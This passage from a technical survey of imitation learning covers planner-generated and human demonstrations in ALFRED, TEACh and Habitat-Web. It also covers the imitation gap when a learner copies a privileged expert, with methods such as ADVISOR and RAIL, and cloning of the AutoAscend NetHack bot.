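3. Turn the tap on.
4. Turn the tap off.
5. Pick up the object.
6. Put it at its destination.

If the object needs slicing, the agent adds steps to pick up a knife, slice the object and leave the knife in the sink. Min and colleagues wrote all the templates by hand in less than 20 minutes.

The rest of the agent builds a map from camera images, predicts where unseen objects might be and follows computed paths to them. It does not learn which actions to take from ALFRED's demonstrations. Given only the one-sentence goal, the agent completed 24.5% of test tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 16.3% for the best previous system given only the goal. Adding ALFRED's step-by-step instructions raised this to 26.5%, a small gain that makes sense if the task type and its details already determine most of the plan.

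Later systems kept this approach, and recovering the generator's inputs became a standard first step. *Prompter* (2022) reused FILM's classifiers and always turned an "examine in light" task into picking up the object and switching on a floor lamp. *DISCO* (2024) has a language module that maps instructions to what the paper calls "the internal parameters of ALFRED", and then applies one template per task type. It kept the mapping so that comparisons with earlier systems would be fair.

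So the reverse-engineering is real. How much it helps is another matter. Min and colleagues replaced the template system with a language module that did not assume templates, and measured success in unfamiliar validation rooms. They also gave the original agent perfect information about parts of the task:

| Version of FILM | Success |
|---|---|
| Without templates | 18.0% |
| Standard | 20.1% |
| Perfect object outlines and distances | 55.1% |
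| The same, plus perfect understanding of the instruction | 62.5% |

The templates added about two percentage points, while perfect vision added 35. The two-point gain may understate how much the planner's regularity helps, since a module without templates can still learn the same fixed sequences from the training data. But a solver with the right sequence still had to recognise and find the objects. In 42% of its failures in unfamiliar rooms, FILM either never found the object or needed one inside a closed cupboard or drawer. The demonstrations contain no searches, so they could not have helped with this.

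The Episodic Transformer, which copied the demonstrations directly, succeeded in 38% of ALFRED test tasks in familiar rooms but only 8.6% in unfamiliar ones. FILM's fixed templates carried over to new rooms much better. With the step-by-step instructions, FILM succeeded in 27.7% of tasks in familiar rooms and 26.5% in unfamiliar ones. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), the leading ALFRED systems of the time used maps, and some combined them with symbolic planners, which made them closer in structure to the program that had generated the data.

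TEACh can also be reverse-engineered in this way, though less easily. People chose the actions, but each session still belongs to one of 12 task types with formally defined success conditions. For every task type, Zhang and colleagues listed the object states needed to complete it, such as sliced bread for toast, and used the list to label subgoals throughout the dataset. However, TEACh has no fixed sequence of actions for getting from one subgoal to the next.

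Padmakumar and colleagues spent about 150 hours writing rules for an artificial Commander and Follower. Their Commander could read the unmet conditions from the simulator and compute shortest paths for the Follower. The pair completed 24.4% of sessions, including about half of the coffee tasks, but no sandwiches or breakfasts. For four of the 12 task types, the team never got the rules to work. Even on tasks the scripts could complete, they needed more actions than people did. Making coffee took the scripted pair 120 actions in total, compared with 72 for a human pair. Privileged information therefore doesn't guarantee a short demonstration if the script that uses it is clumsy.

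DANLI's results cast doubt on the conclusion Padmakumar and colleagues had reached a year earlier, that a planner-based solution was "not reasonable" for TEACh. DANLI predicts subgoals from the conversation, builds a symbolic description of the room from camera images and runs a PDDL planner on it. When it needs an object it hasn't seen, it adds an imaginary one to the plan and searches for a real one. It can replan if an action fails. On a revised version of the dialogue-history test, it succeeded in 16.7% of cases in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 7.4% for the Episodic Transformer. Its path was shorter than the human one in about a quarter of the cases that Zhang and colleagues compared, which were apparently the cases where it succeeded.

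The two results are compatible because the rule-based pair had to handle both sides of the conversation and depended on hand-written procedures, whereas DANLI only had to act and could plan afresh. Like FILM, DANLI was weak at finding objects, and it succeeded in 3.7% of the sessions that required a search. All of these figures are from 2021 and 2022. Vision and language models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are more useful for identifying the difficulties than for judging what agents can do now.

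### Separating information, error and habit

A human demonstration can be longer than a planner's because the person has less information, makes mistakes, or wants something other than the shortest path. The best evidence on the effect of having less information comes from a small test in which Shridhar and colleagues asked five people to carry out 100 ALFRED tasks in unfamiliar rooms. They had the written instructions, the same actions as the models and some time to practise.

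People following ALFRED's instructions succeeded in 91% of tasks. Their path-weighted score, which compares the number of actions they took with the planner's demonstration, was 85.8%. On the tasks they completed, they were about 94% as efficient as the planner, compared with about 45% for people searching Habitat-Web's houses. Most of the human inefficiency disappeared when people had instructions on where to go. The gap may also reflect ALFRED's single-room tasks, which involve less searching, but clumsiness alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

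People with the same information also perform differently, so information doesn't explain everything. Average SPL for individual Habitat-Web workers ranged from 25% to 68%. The best worker's average covers only six episodes, so luck may have played a part, but some people were probably more careful or more used to this kind of game. In ALFRED, the remaining 9% of failures could reflect slips, unclear instructions or the rule that ended an attempt after too many failed actions.

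Both human datasets probably understate how often people make mistakes. Habitat-Web accepted only recordings that reached the target, and the TEACh benchmarks leave out unsuccessful sessions, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that people corrected.

Differences in habits and aims are the hardest to measure. The Habitat-Web team collected 20 recordings of people searching for a cabinet from the same starting point. People went to different cabinets, and even those who chose the same one took different routes. These choices aren't necessarily errors, since any cabinet would do and nobody had asked for the shortest route. A shortest-path expert that always goes to the nearest cabinet would take essentially the same route all 20 times.

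Some apparent habits come from the recording method. In Habitat-Web's pick-and-place task, the software logged a "do nothing" action for every 50 milliseconds in which the person pressed no key, so a one-second pause adds 20 steps to the demonstration. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that people used these pauses to plan their next moves. The planner finishes computing before the recording starts, so its demonstrations contain no such pauses.

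The causes can also overlap within one demonstration. In a TEACh coffee session, the Commander sends the Follower to the wrong place for a mug. The Follower looks around, finds nothing and asks for help, and the Commander corrects the instruction. The detour results from both the Commander's mistake and the Follower's lack of information, but behaviour cloning would treat every step of it as the correct action.

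## Copying an expert that sees more than the learner

A planner that knows where the mug is goes straight to it, but its actions can be impossible to predict from what the learner sees. Suppose the robot stands in a hallway with two closed doors, and the mug is behind the left door in some houses and the right door in others. The hallway looks the same either way, but the planner always turns toward the mug. More training data won't help the learner choose the correct door, because nothing it observes in the hallway shows where the mug is.

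In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) worked out what a learner does when it copies an expert that sees more than it can. This difference in what they see causes the imitation gap.

### Policy averaging

Let $s$ be a state and $f(s)$ what the learner observes there, including anything it remembers. Let $\pi^E(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in that state. If the learner's network can represent any policy based on its observations, the policy with the lowest behaviour-cloning loss is

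$$\pi^{*}(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^{E}(a\mid S)\;\big|\;f(S)=o\bigr]$$

where $S$ is a state drawn from the training data. For each observation $o$, the best copy plays the average of the expert's actions over all the states that look the same to the learner. States that come up more often in training count for more.

The proof starts by grouping the training states by observation. The learner has to use the same action probabilities $\pi$ for every state in a group, so its loss on the group depends only on the expert's average action probabilities, $\bar\pi$. That loss splits into two parts:

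$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log\pi(a)=-\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log\bar\pi(a)+\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\log\frac{\bar\pi(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The learner cannot affect the first part. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the loss is smallest when $\pi=\bar\pi$.

If the mug is behind the left door in 70% of the training houses, the learner turns left 70% of the time. More training does not reduce the first part of the loss, which is 0.61 for this decision.

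The average contains some useful information about where mugs tend to be, but it is a poor rule for searching. A robot that turns left 70% of the time picks the correct door first in 58% of houses, whereas one that always starts on the left does so in 70%. The expert also never peeks into a room to check, so no average of its actions includes peeking.

The result also applies outside robotics. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same averaging rule for language models that learn from a teacher with access to a reference solution.

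### Four doors

Averaging can produce a worse policy than ignoring the expert would. Weihs and colleagues show this with a problem called Poisoned Doors. In the version with four doors, door 1 has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it earns a reward of 1. Doors 2, 3 and 4 are unlocked. In each episode, one of these three, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the other two each give a penalty of 2.

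The expert knows which door is the good one and opens it, earning 2 every time. To the learner, all episodes look the same at the start, so it copies the average and opens doors 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability. Its expected reward is

$$\frac{2-2-2}{3}=-\frac{2}{3}$$

The learner can earn 1 by entering the code, which is the best it can do without knowing which door is good. The expert never demonstrates this because it always has a better option.

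Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning doesn't easily fix the cloned policy, because the policy has learned to avoid door 1. It must first unlearn that and then find the code by chance. In the experiments by Weihs and colleagues, the code had ten symbols with three options each, so there were 59,049 possible codes.

### A corridor with two ends

The average also depends on which states the training data contains. In a simple example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is ten cells away, at either end with equal probability. The robot sees one cell in each direction and remembers everything it has seen and done. The expert knows where the goal is and always reaches it in ten steps.

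Without that knowledge, the robot does best by choosing a side and walking nine steps, until it can see the end. If the goal is there, the robot needs one more step, for a total of 10. If not, it has to turn round and walk 19 steps to the other end, for a total of 28. The average is 19 steps.

**The expert labels states reached by random exploration.** This is essentially the case that Weihs and colleagues analyse. Until the robot has seen an end, its random moves give it no information about the goal. The expert labels half of these states "left" and the other half "right", so the copy moves left or right with equal probability at every step.

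After $t$ steps, the squared distance of this kind of random walk from its start is $t$ on average, so the copy takes an average of $9^2=81$ steps to get nine cells away and see an end. Choosing a side and walking straight toward it would take nine. Seeing an end reveals where the goal is, and the copy then walks straight there, which brings its average total to 91 steps.

**The data contains only the expert's own paths.** What follows is derived from the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues, who do not work through this case.

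At the first step, half of the training paths go left and half go right, so the copy picks a side at random. Suppose it moves right. Its memory now includes that move, and every training path that began with a step right continued right. The average over matching states therefore puts all the probability on moving right, so the copy keeps going that way.

This leads to the goal in 10 steps half the time and to an empty end the other half. No expert path went to an empty end, so the training loss does not constrain what the copy does there. It might turn round or keep walking into the wall.

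The copy may find the goal only half the time, even though it predicts 95% of the expert's actions correctly. Its loss is 0.69 on the first step and zero on the other nine, so this failure is almost impossible to detect from the loss.

An experiment by Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, comes close to testing this prediction. In their Corners task, the agent starts in the centre of a nine-by-nine grid, and the target is in one of the four corners. Only the teacher knows which corner. The student sees its own position and its previous move, so it can tell which direction it has chosen. A student cloned from the teacher's paths succeeded in 24% of episodes, about the rate expected of an agent that runs to a random corner and never recovers from a wrong choice.

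### When the gap vanishes

Privileged information doesn't always create a gap. Mammadov and colleagues give a sufficient condition for perfect copying, which is that the expert's action must not depend on anything hidden once the learner's observations are given:

$$a^{E}\perp o^{E}\mid o$$

Here $a^E$ is the expert's action, $o^E$ is the expert's observation, $o$ is the learner's observation, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". If someone already knew everything the learner had observed, also knowing what the expert observes would not help them predict the expert's next action.

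For example, SPOC's arm script reads an object's exact coordinates from the simulator. The learner can copy the arm's movements closely when the object is in clear view of the camera, because it can estimate the same coordinates from the image, but it can't do this when the object is behind a cupboard door.

To check that missing information caused their students' failures, Mammadov and colleagues repeated their experiments with students that had the same information as the teacher. Every method they compared, including plain behaviour cloning, then matched or nearly matched the teacher's performance.

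The size of the mismatch also matters. Weihs and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of the corridor, with a reward in one corner of a square grid, and varied how far the student and the teacher could see. Each teacher was optimal for its own range. Students that cloned a teacher with the same range were nearly optimal, but those that cloned a teacher that could see even slightly farther did much worse. However, the largest mismatches were not always the most harmful.

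Human demonstrators can cause the same problem. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from human pickers. A person can feel that a fruit is too hard and leave it on the branch, but a robot with only a camera cannot see why. The robot should turn the fruit to inspect the other side, which the person did not need to do. The Habitat-Web players avoided this problem because they searched with no more information than the robot had.

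### How memory narrows the gap

A learner with memory can use past observations as well as its current camera image. If it remembers that the kitchen was empty, it can rule out the houses where the mug is in the kitchen, so the average covers fewer possibilities. Sometimes the history eventually identifies the hidden fact, and from then on the learner can copy the expert exactly.

But memory can also mislead a learner trained only on expert paths. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies the "latching effect", in which a policy simply repeats its past actions. Earlier researchers had seen this effect in steering, braking and acceleration.

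Their test problem is a choice between five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one but sometimes presses another. After each press, the learner receives feedback that is sometimes wrong. Suppose both error rates are 10%, and the learner presses a button at random and gets negative feedback:

- When a button is correct, the expert presses it 90% of the time. When a different one is correct, the expert presses it only 2.5% of the time. If the learner treats its own press as the expert's, the press counts as evidence of 36 to 1 that the button is correct.
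- The negative feedback counts as evidence of 9 to 1 that it is wrong.

Together, they make the learner's randomly chosen button four times as likely to be correct as any other button. With five buttons, that is a probability of 50%, whereas the feedback alone would put it below 3%. The learner is therefore much more likely to press the same button again than any other, and each repeat strengthens the mistake. In some of the settings Swamy and colleagues tried, the cloned policy repeated its first choice for 2,000 steps and was right one time in five.

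A less reliable expert would have made a better teacher here. If the expert chose wrongly half the time, a press would count as only 4-to-1 evidence, and the feedback would outweigh it. This fits the experiments, in which cloning worked in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes.

The remedy is to train on histories the learner produced itself, as DAgger does. The learner's past presses then carry no information about the correct button, so it has to rely on the feedback. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way can match the expert's long-run average performance, as long as the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes.

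In the corridor, though, a learner that is correctly uncertain about where the goal is goes back to the random walk, because it chooses a new direction at every step. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having the expert take over from the learner and using the rest of the expert's path as the training target. This trains the learner to pick one possibility and follow it through.

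Their method, ASTEROID, works in rounds. Suppose a goal is behind one of three doors, A, B or C, and stays there for several attempts:

1. The student first learns from the expert's paths alone, so it picks a door at random on every attempt.
2. The student makes one attempt, and the expert then shows the correct path for the same goal. When the student has tried A and failed, the expert goes to B or C but never to A. The student learns to avoid the door that failed.
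3. The student makes two attempts before the expert steps in. After failures at A and B, the expert always goes to C, so the student learns to do the same.

The expert never searches, but the student learns to search because the average now covers only the possibilities its own history has not ruled out. Across 11 environments, Poddar and colleagues found that ASTEROID earned about twice the reward of other methods with the same number of attempts. It also needed up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning. On a real robot finding and picking up a cube with its cameras off, it increased success by 40% over ordinary cloning, though in only ten trials.

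This approach depends on the expert's actions being informative. In the corridor they are, because walking to an end reveals whether the goal is there. In Poisoned Doors, the learner would still never try the combination lock, because the expert never opens door 1, whatever is behind the others. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't teach the learner to discover the hidden fact if doing so requires an action the expert never takes.

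### Imitating only where it is possible

Reinforcement learning can discover actions the expert never takes, because it rewards outcomes. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, combines it with imitation and adjusts the balance for each state:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(S)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(S)+(1-w(S))\,L_{\text{reward}}(S)\bigr],\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

The distance $d(s)$ estimates how badly a pure imitator would fail to match the expert in state $s$. ADVISOR adds a second output to the learner's network, an auxiliary policy trained by imitation alone. The distance is the KL divergence between the expert's action and this policy. The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly the weight on imitation falls as the distance grows.

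In the middle of the corridor, the expert puts all its probability on one direction and the auxiliary policy splits its probability evenly between two, so $d=\ln 2$. With $\alpha=4$, one of the values used in the experiments, the weight on imitation is $2^{-4}$, or about 6%. At the start of Poisoned Doors, with three equally likely options, the weight is $3^{-4}$, or about 1%. When the goal is in view, the auxiliary policy matches the expert and the weight is close to 100%.

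Weihs and colleagues also built a task in which the agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In one version the grid is dark until the agent uses a light switch. The expert follows the shortest path from a full map, so it walks safely through the dark and never touches the switch. Its demonstrations pair black images with perfect moves. The table shows the average reward for the best method of each type, with a maximum of 1 in the lava tasks:

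| Training | Poisoned Doors | Lava, lit | Lava, light switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Both, in sequence or in a fixed mix | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Imitation alone works well in the lit version, where the learner can see most of what it needs. It fails completely in the switch version, even though that version has a smaller grid and fewer lava streams. On Poisoned Doors, the imitation score is close to the −0.67 that the averaging result predicts.

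ADVISOR found the ten-symbol code when reinforcement learning alone did not, presumably because the expert could still supply the next symbol once the learner had chosen door 1. The code is always the same, so the learner can copy it exactly. The learner needed rewards only to learn to choose door 1.

Weihs and colleagues designed several of these tasks to study the gap, so the tasks suit the method. The gains in realistic houses were smaller. When the robot knew the direction and distance of its destination but had no map, ADVISOR reached it in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. In object search, ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning at first but ended up slightly behind it, with 29.9% against 31.6%. Imitation alone reached 13.6%.

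ADVISOR also needs a reward and a simulator in which the learner can practise, so it gives up part of what makes cloning attractive.

### Training an expert that the learner can copy

Another approach is to change the expert. In many robotics projects, the expert is itself a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning with full access to the simulator. Its training can therefore take the learner's limits into account.

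Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward whenever the student can't predict the teacher's action. The teacher maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,a)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $r$ is the task reward, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the policies of the teacher and the student. Rendering camera images for the student at every step would be slow, so a third network estimates what the student would do from the teacher's observations. The two policies also share their final layers, which turn an internal description of the scene into an action.

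In the simplest test, a short route to the goal runs through a maze of safe cells and lava. Only the teacher can tell the safe cells from the lava. An ordinary teacher takes the short route, and its students fail to follow it. With the penalty, the teacher goes around the maze, and the student copies it successfully.

Another test of the method used a simulated drone that had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew the pillars' positions, and the student had a forward-facing camera. Ordinary teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights but often flew without facing the obstacles. Students trained on them by behavior cloning succeeded in 5% of flights, and those trained with DAgger in 8%. With the full method, the teacher turned the camera in the direction of flight, and its students succeeded in 46%. Most of the improvement came from the shared layers, since students reached 38% even when the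 teacher wasn't trained to be predictable.

That pressure mattered more when a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking the student's view of the handle. The success rate was 16% for cloning, 34% for DAgger, 61% with shared layers alone and 88% with the full method. The paper's text gives somewhat different figures but the same ranking.

RAIL, a method from Mammadov and colleagues, goes further by hiding information from the teacher. One network encodes the teacher's observation and another encodes the student's. Training makes the two codes similar when they describe the same state and dissimilar when they describe different states, so they mostly keep information that both observations contain. The teacher's policy receives only the teacher's code. After training, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

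The reward must not influence the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed it to, the encoders let private information through because it helped the teacher, and the student's success rate in Corners fell from 100% to 28%. When they blocked the reward's influence, they could identify the target corner from the teacher's code 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

They compared the methods in Corners and three other tasks. In TunnelVision, the agent crosses a field of obstacles, and the teacher sees every neighbouring cell while the student sees only the three in front. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. The fourth task, QuarterCheetah, measures total reward instead of success. The students' success rates in the other three were:

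| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

In the first two tasks, a student trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher did as well as RAIL's student and far better than the students that copied an ordinary privileged teacher. These grids are small enough to learn by trial and error, so the main evidence for RAIL comes from CollectHealth and QuarterCheetah. On QuarterCheetah, RAIL's student earned a total reward of 2,510, compared with 1,824 for reinforcement learning without a teacher.

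Neither method applies directly to a planner, which has no weights to train. Similarly, Weihs and colleagues set aside a concurrent method for adapting the teacher because their experts were fixed. But a programmer can get some of the same effect by limiting what a script can read. For instance, frontier exploration bases its moves on the area seen so far, although its target and map may still be hidden from a learner.

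### Inferring what the expert wants

ADVISOR and the methods that retrain the teacher all need a reward function. Vuorio and colleagues try to avoid needing one by inferring the expert's goals from its demonstrations.

Their main example has two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. Listening at the doors costs 1 and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it opens the right door without listening. An imitator opens a door at random. With $\gamma$ as the discount factor, a number just below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards, the average results are

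$$\text{imitator: } \frac{10-100}{2}\,\gamma=-45\gamma,\qquad \text{listener: } 10\gamma-1$$

The demonstrations show that the expert likes gold and avoids tigers, but they reveal nothing about the cost of listening. A standard method for inferring rewards may treat every action the expert never took as equally bad. The Bayesian approach therefore has three steps:

1. Infer a probability distribution over the expert's rewards from its demonstrations, taking into account that the expert knew something hidden.
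2. Add a prior belief about how costly it is to explore, for the states where exploration is possible.
3. Compute the policy that makes the best trade-off between exploring and acting under these beliefs.

The first step has to account for the hidden fact because the expert's choices can otherwise mislead the learner. Vuorio and colleagues tested an environment in which the better of two routes was usually closed, so the expert mostly took the worse one. A method that ignored the closure inferred the wrong rewards and learned a worse policy.

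The second step controls how cautious the agent is. If the prior makes exploring almost as rewarding as finding the gold, the agent listens many times before it opens a door. If the two are equally rewarding, it never stops listening. If the prior heavily penalizes exploring, the agent guesses a door, as the imitator does. In a larger grid with image observations, a middle range of values gave results similar to a hand-written reward, while the version without a prior began by choosing a door at random.

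Someone still has to specify which states are safe to explore and roughly how large a penalty exploring carries, which is easy with two doors but much harder in a house. The agent in the experiments also had an exact method for working out the hidden fact from its history, which a real robot would have to learn. With this approach, a learner can go beyond its demonstrations without a reward signal, but only because people supply the missing information in another form.

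### When copying beats reinforcement learning

Using reinforcement learning from the start avoids the risk that an expert will mislead the learner. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with copying an expert on simulated walking and running. The experts knew the exact state of the body, while the learners had only a few recent camera images, which show most of what matters but not everything.

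When the simulated bodies responded predictably to each action, copying the expert with DAgger gave the best results on all three (a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid) and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Plain behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid.

The result changed when Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Giving the learner more past images sometimes improved reinforcement learning further, but it did not improve DAgger.

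They explain the difference with a simplified model in which each observation has a small probability $\delta$ of being misleading. If the world is predictable, the learner can combine successive observations and quickly become more certain of the state. Given enough past images, its total mismatch with the expert then stays roughly proportional to $\delta$, however long the task is. If the state changes randomly, old observations soon become useless and the learner keeps misreading its situation. In the worst case, the mismatch then grows in proportion to $\delta$ times the number of steps. With a misreading rate of 1%, for example, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one misreading.

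A policy trained by reinforcement learning has the same poor observations as one trained by imitation, but it learns the actions that work best under that uncertainty. Imitation trains the policy to reproduce actions that make sense only with knowledge of the exact state. For example, a robot unsure of its footing might do best with a short, careful step, even if the expert would take a long step left in one state and right in another.

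This suggests choosing an expert whose actions change less abruptly from one state to the next. Song and colleagues trained experts under different amounts of motor noise, then had learners copy them at one fixed noise level. Some experts trained with more noise than the learners faced produced better learners than the expert trained at the same level did, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the learner's environment had no noise.

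The comparison leaves out tasks in which the agent has to act to gather information. A robot looking for a mug has to decide to open a door, whereas a walking robot learns about its posture by continuing to walk. Corners is closer to the mug search. Reinforcement learning succeeded there every time and DAgger 38% of the time, even though only the choice of target was random.

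## Copying a script whose internal state is not recorded

An expert can be hard to copy even when it has no observations that the learner lacks. Many scripts carry variables from one step to the next, such as a counter, a current mode or a list of unfinished subgoals. These variables help determine the script's actions, but a demonstration contains only observations and actions.

Take a simple script for a game character with at most 15 points of health:

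```
mode = explore
every turn:
    if health < 5:                         mode = flee
    else if mode = flee and health < 10:   keep fleeing
    else if a monster is in view:          mode = fight
    else:                                  mode = explore
    make the next move for this mode
```

The two thresholds stop the character from rushing back into a fight as soon as it regains one point of health. They also make the script's next action ambiguous on some screens. When the character has seven points of health and a rat is in the next square, the script attacks if health has been falling from 15, but steps away if health has been recovering from 4.

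A learner that sees only the current screen averages the two actions, just as it would when copying an expert with privileged information. Suppose three-quarters of these screens in the training data come from fights. The best copy then attacks with 75% probability on every turn, whatever it did on the turn before. If a retreat takes six such turns in a row, the copy completes it about once in 4,000 attempts.

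### What the history reveals

The planner's knowledge of where the mug is may be impossible to infer from anything the learner has seen. A script's mode is different. Let $m_t$ be the script's variables at step $t$, $o_t$ its observation and $a_t$ its action. The script then consists of two rules:

$$m_t=u(m_{t-1},o_t),\qquad a_t=g(m_t,o_t)$$

The variables start at fixed values $m_0$, so anyone who knows the rule $u$ can compute $m_1$ from the first observation, $m_2$ from the second, and so on. If the script makes no random choices and reads only what the learner observes, the full history of observations determines every action, so a policy that uses this history can copy the script perfectly. In the example, a learner that remembers health dropping to 4 can infer that the character is still fleeing.

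Finding that copy is harder, because the learner has to work out $u$ from examples that never show $m$. The learner also needs a long enough memory. If it remembers only the last 50 observations, it goes back to averaging whenever an action depends on something that happened earlier. It can instead guess the mode from its previous action, since a step away from the rat suggests flee mode. But this can cause the latching effect that Swamy and colleagues studied, in which one mistaken step away leads to more.

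### AutoAscend

NetHack is a good test of how much this matters. It is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. The player descends about 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and returns to the surface. The dungeon changes with every game, and death is permanent. Winning takes hundreds of thousands of steps.

AutoAscend is a hand-written program that won a NetHack competition for AI agents in 2021. The competition report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), gives its median score as about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry that used a neural network. No entry came close to winning the game.

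The program is built from strategies such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing. According to its documentation, *AutoAscend*, each strategy has a starting condition and a behaviour, and one strategy can interrupt another. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and healing can interrupt fighting. The program's overall plan is to keep the character on the first dungeon level until it reaches experience level 8, then descend quickly, as *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes.

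AutoAscend also records the layout of levels it has left, how often it has searched each square, and how old each corpse is, since old corpses are dangerous to eat. None of this appears on the current screen.

AutoAscend's rule for praying shows how far back a learner may have to remember. In NetHack, prayer can save a starving character, but praying again too soon can be fatal. AutoAscend prays as a last resort when the character is fainting from hunger, but only if at least 500 turns have passed since its last prayer. The bot can therefore pray in one case and not in another, even though the screen shows the same fainting character. A typical AutoAscend game has about 1.4 keypresses per turn, so the learner would have to remember a prayer from roughly 700 steps earlier.

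Hidden program state is only part of what a learner lacks in NetHack. AutoAscend can also read structured information from the game software, including the character's inventory, that most training recordings leave out.

### The NetHack Learning Dataset

*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released two large collections of NetHack games. AutoAscend played one set, and people played the other on a public server between 2009 and 2020.

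| | Bot games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 109,545 | 1,511,228 |
| Players | 1 | 48,454 |
| Recorded steps | 3.5 billion | 9.9 billion |
| Includes keypresses | yes | no |
| Mean score | 10,105 | 127,218 |
| Median score | 5,422 | 836 |

The typical human game is short and poor, but a minority of experts raise the human mean far above the bot's. The human games include about 22,000 wins, while the bot's games cover only the early and middle parts of the game.

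A network cloned from the bot's games scored 554 on average, about 5% of the bot's mean. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations reached 868, and combining it with cloning reached 1,282. The cloned network had billions of examples from a single consistent expert, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain its low score.

The human games can't show whether people are easier to copy than the bot, because the server saved what appeared on the screen but not which keys people pressed. In their dataset paper, Hambro and colleagues therefore trained a second network to guess each keypress from two consecutive screens. The policy they cloned from those guesses scored 5.4.

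That figure mostly reflects how the keypresses were guessed. The second network learned from random play, which covers very little of the game, so it had hardly any basis for labelling an expert's moves. The human games also come from many players of very different skill, using several versions of NetHack and different screen layouts. A fair comparison would need human games with recorded keypresses.

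### Recording the bot's strategy

Since AutoAscend is a program, its strategy can be logged. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) added about a dozen lines of code that save the name of the strategy behind each action, then generated a new dataset of 109,907 games. The dataset has 13 labels: 11 for the bot's strategies, one for its opening routine and one for steps where the label is missing.

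The networks trained with strategy labels make each decision in two stages. One part of the network predicts the current strategy, then one of 13 smaller parts, each trained for a single strategy, chooses the action. Training penalises errors in both the strategy and the action. During play, the network has to infer the strategy from the screens because AutoAscend no longer supplies it.

Piterbarg and colleagues tested this on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and on a larger network that adds a transformer, which looks back directly over the last 64 steps. Every network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor. The mean scores were:

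| Network | Training | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | cloning | 658 | 931 |
| Transformer and LSTM | cloning | 1,318 | 1,151 |
| LSTM | cloning and reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 1,551 |
| Transformer and LSTM | cloning and reinforcement learning | 1,326 | 1,346 |

AutoAscend scored 8,556 in the same evaluation. The labels raised the cloned LSTM's score by about 40% but closed only 3.5% of its gap to AutoAscend. Enlarging the unlabelled LSTM in a similar way had no benefit, so the improvement did not come from the labelled network's extra size.

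The labels lowered the larger network's cloning score, which Piterbarg and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The LSTM was too weak to fit the training games well, so the extra structure helped it, whereas the larger network could already fit them too closely.

The cloned networks also rarely got far into the dungeon. The best run of each type averaged a depth of 1.1 to 1.4 levels, compared with 3.1 for AutoAscend. The labelled LSTM survived longer than the unlabelled one but went no deeper.

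These results show that a strategy's name helps little by itself. A label such as "explore" leaves out which square the bot is heading for, which strategy it interrupted and when it last prayed. Even with the label, the network in the prayer example would need to remember the last 700 steps. None of these studies trained a network on AutoAscend's full set of variables, so they don't show how much the rest of the bot's state would help.

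### More data and longer memory

Piterbarg and colleagues also increased the number of training games from 10 to 100,000, but scores levelled off at around 1,000. Doubling the size of the larger network made it perform worse. They concluded that scale alone would not be enough to match the bot.

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, got much further with plain cloning and no strategy labels. They ran AutoAscend until they had 55 billion recorded steps, about 17 times as many as in the labelled dataset. They then trained networks of ten sizes with different amounts of computing, and found that the lowest achievable loss followed a simple curve:

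$$L=a\,C^{\gamma}+b$$

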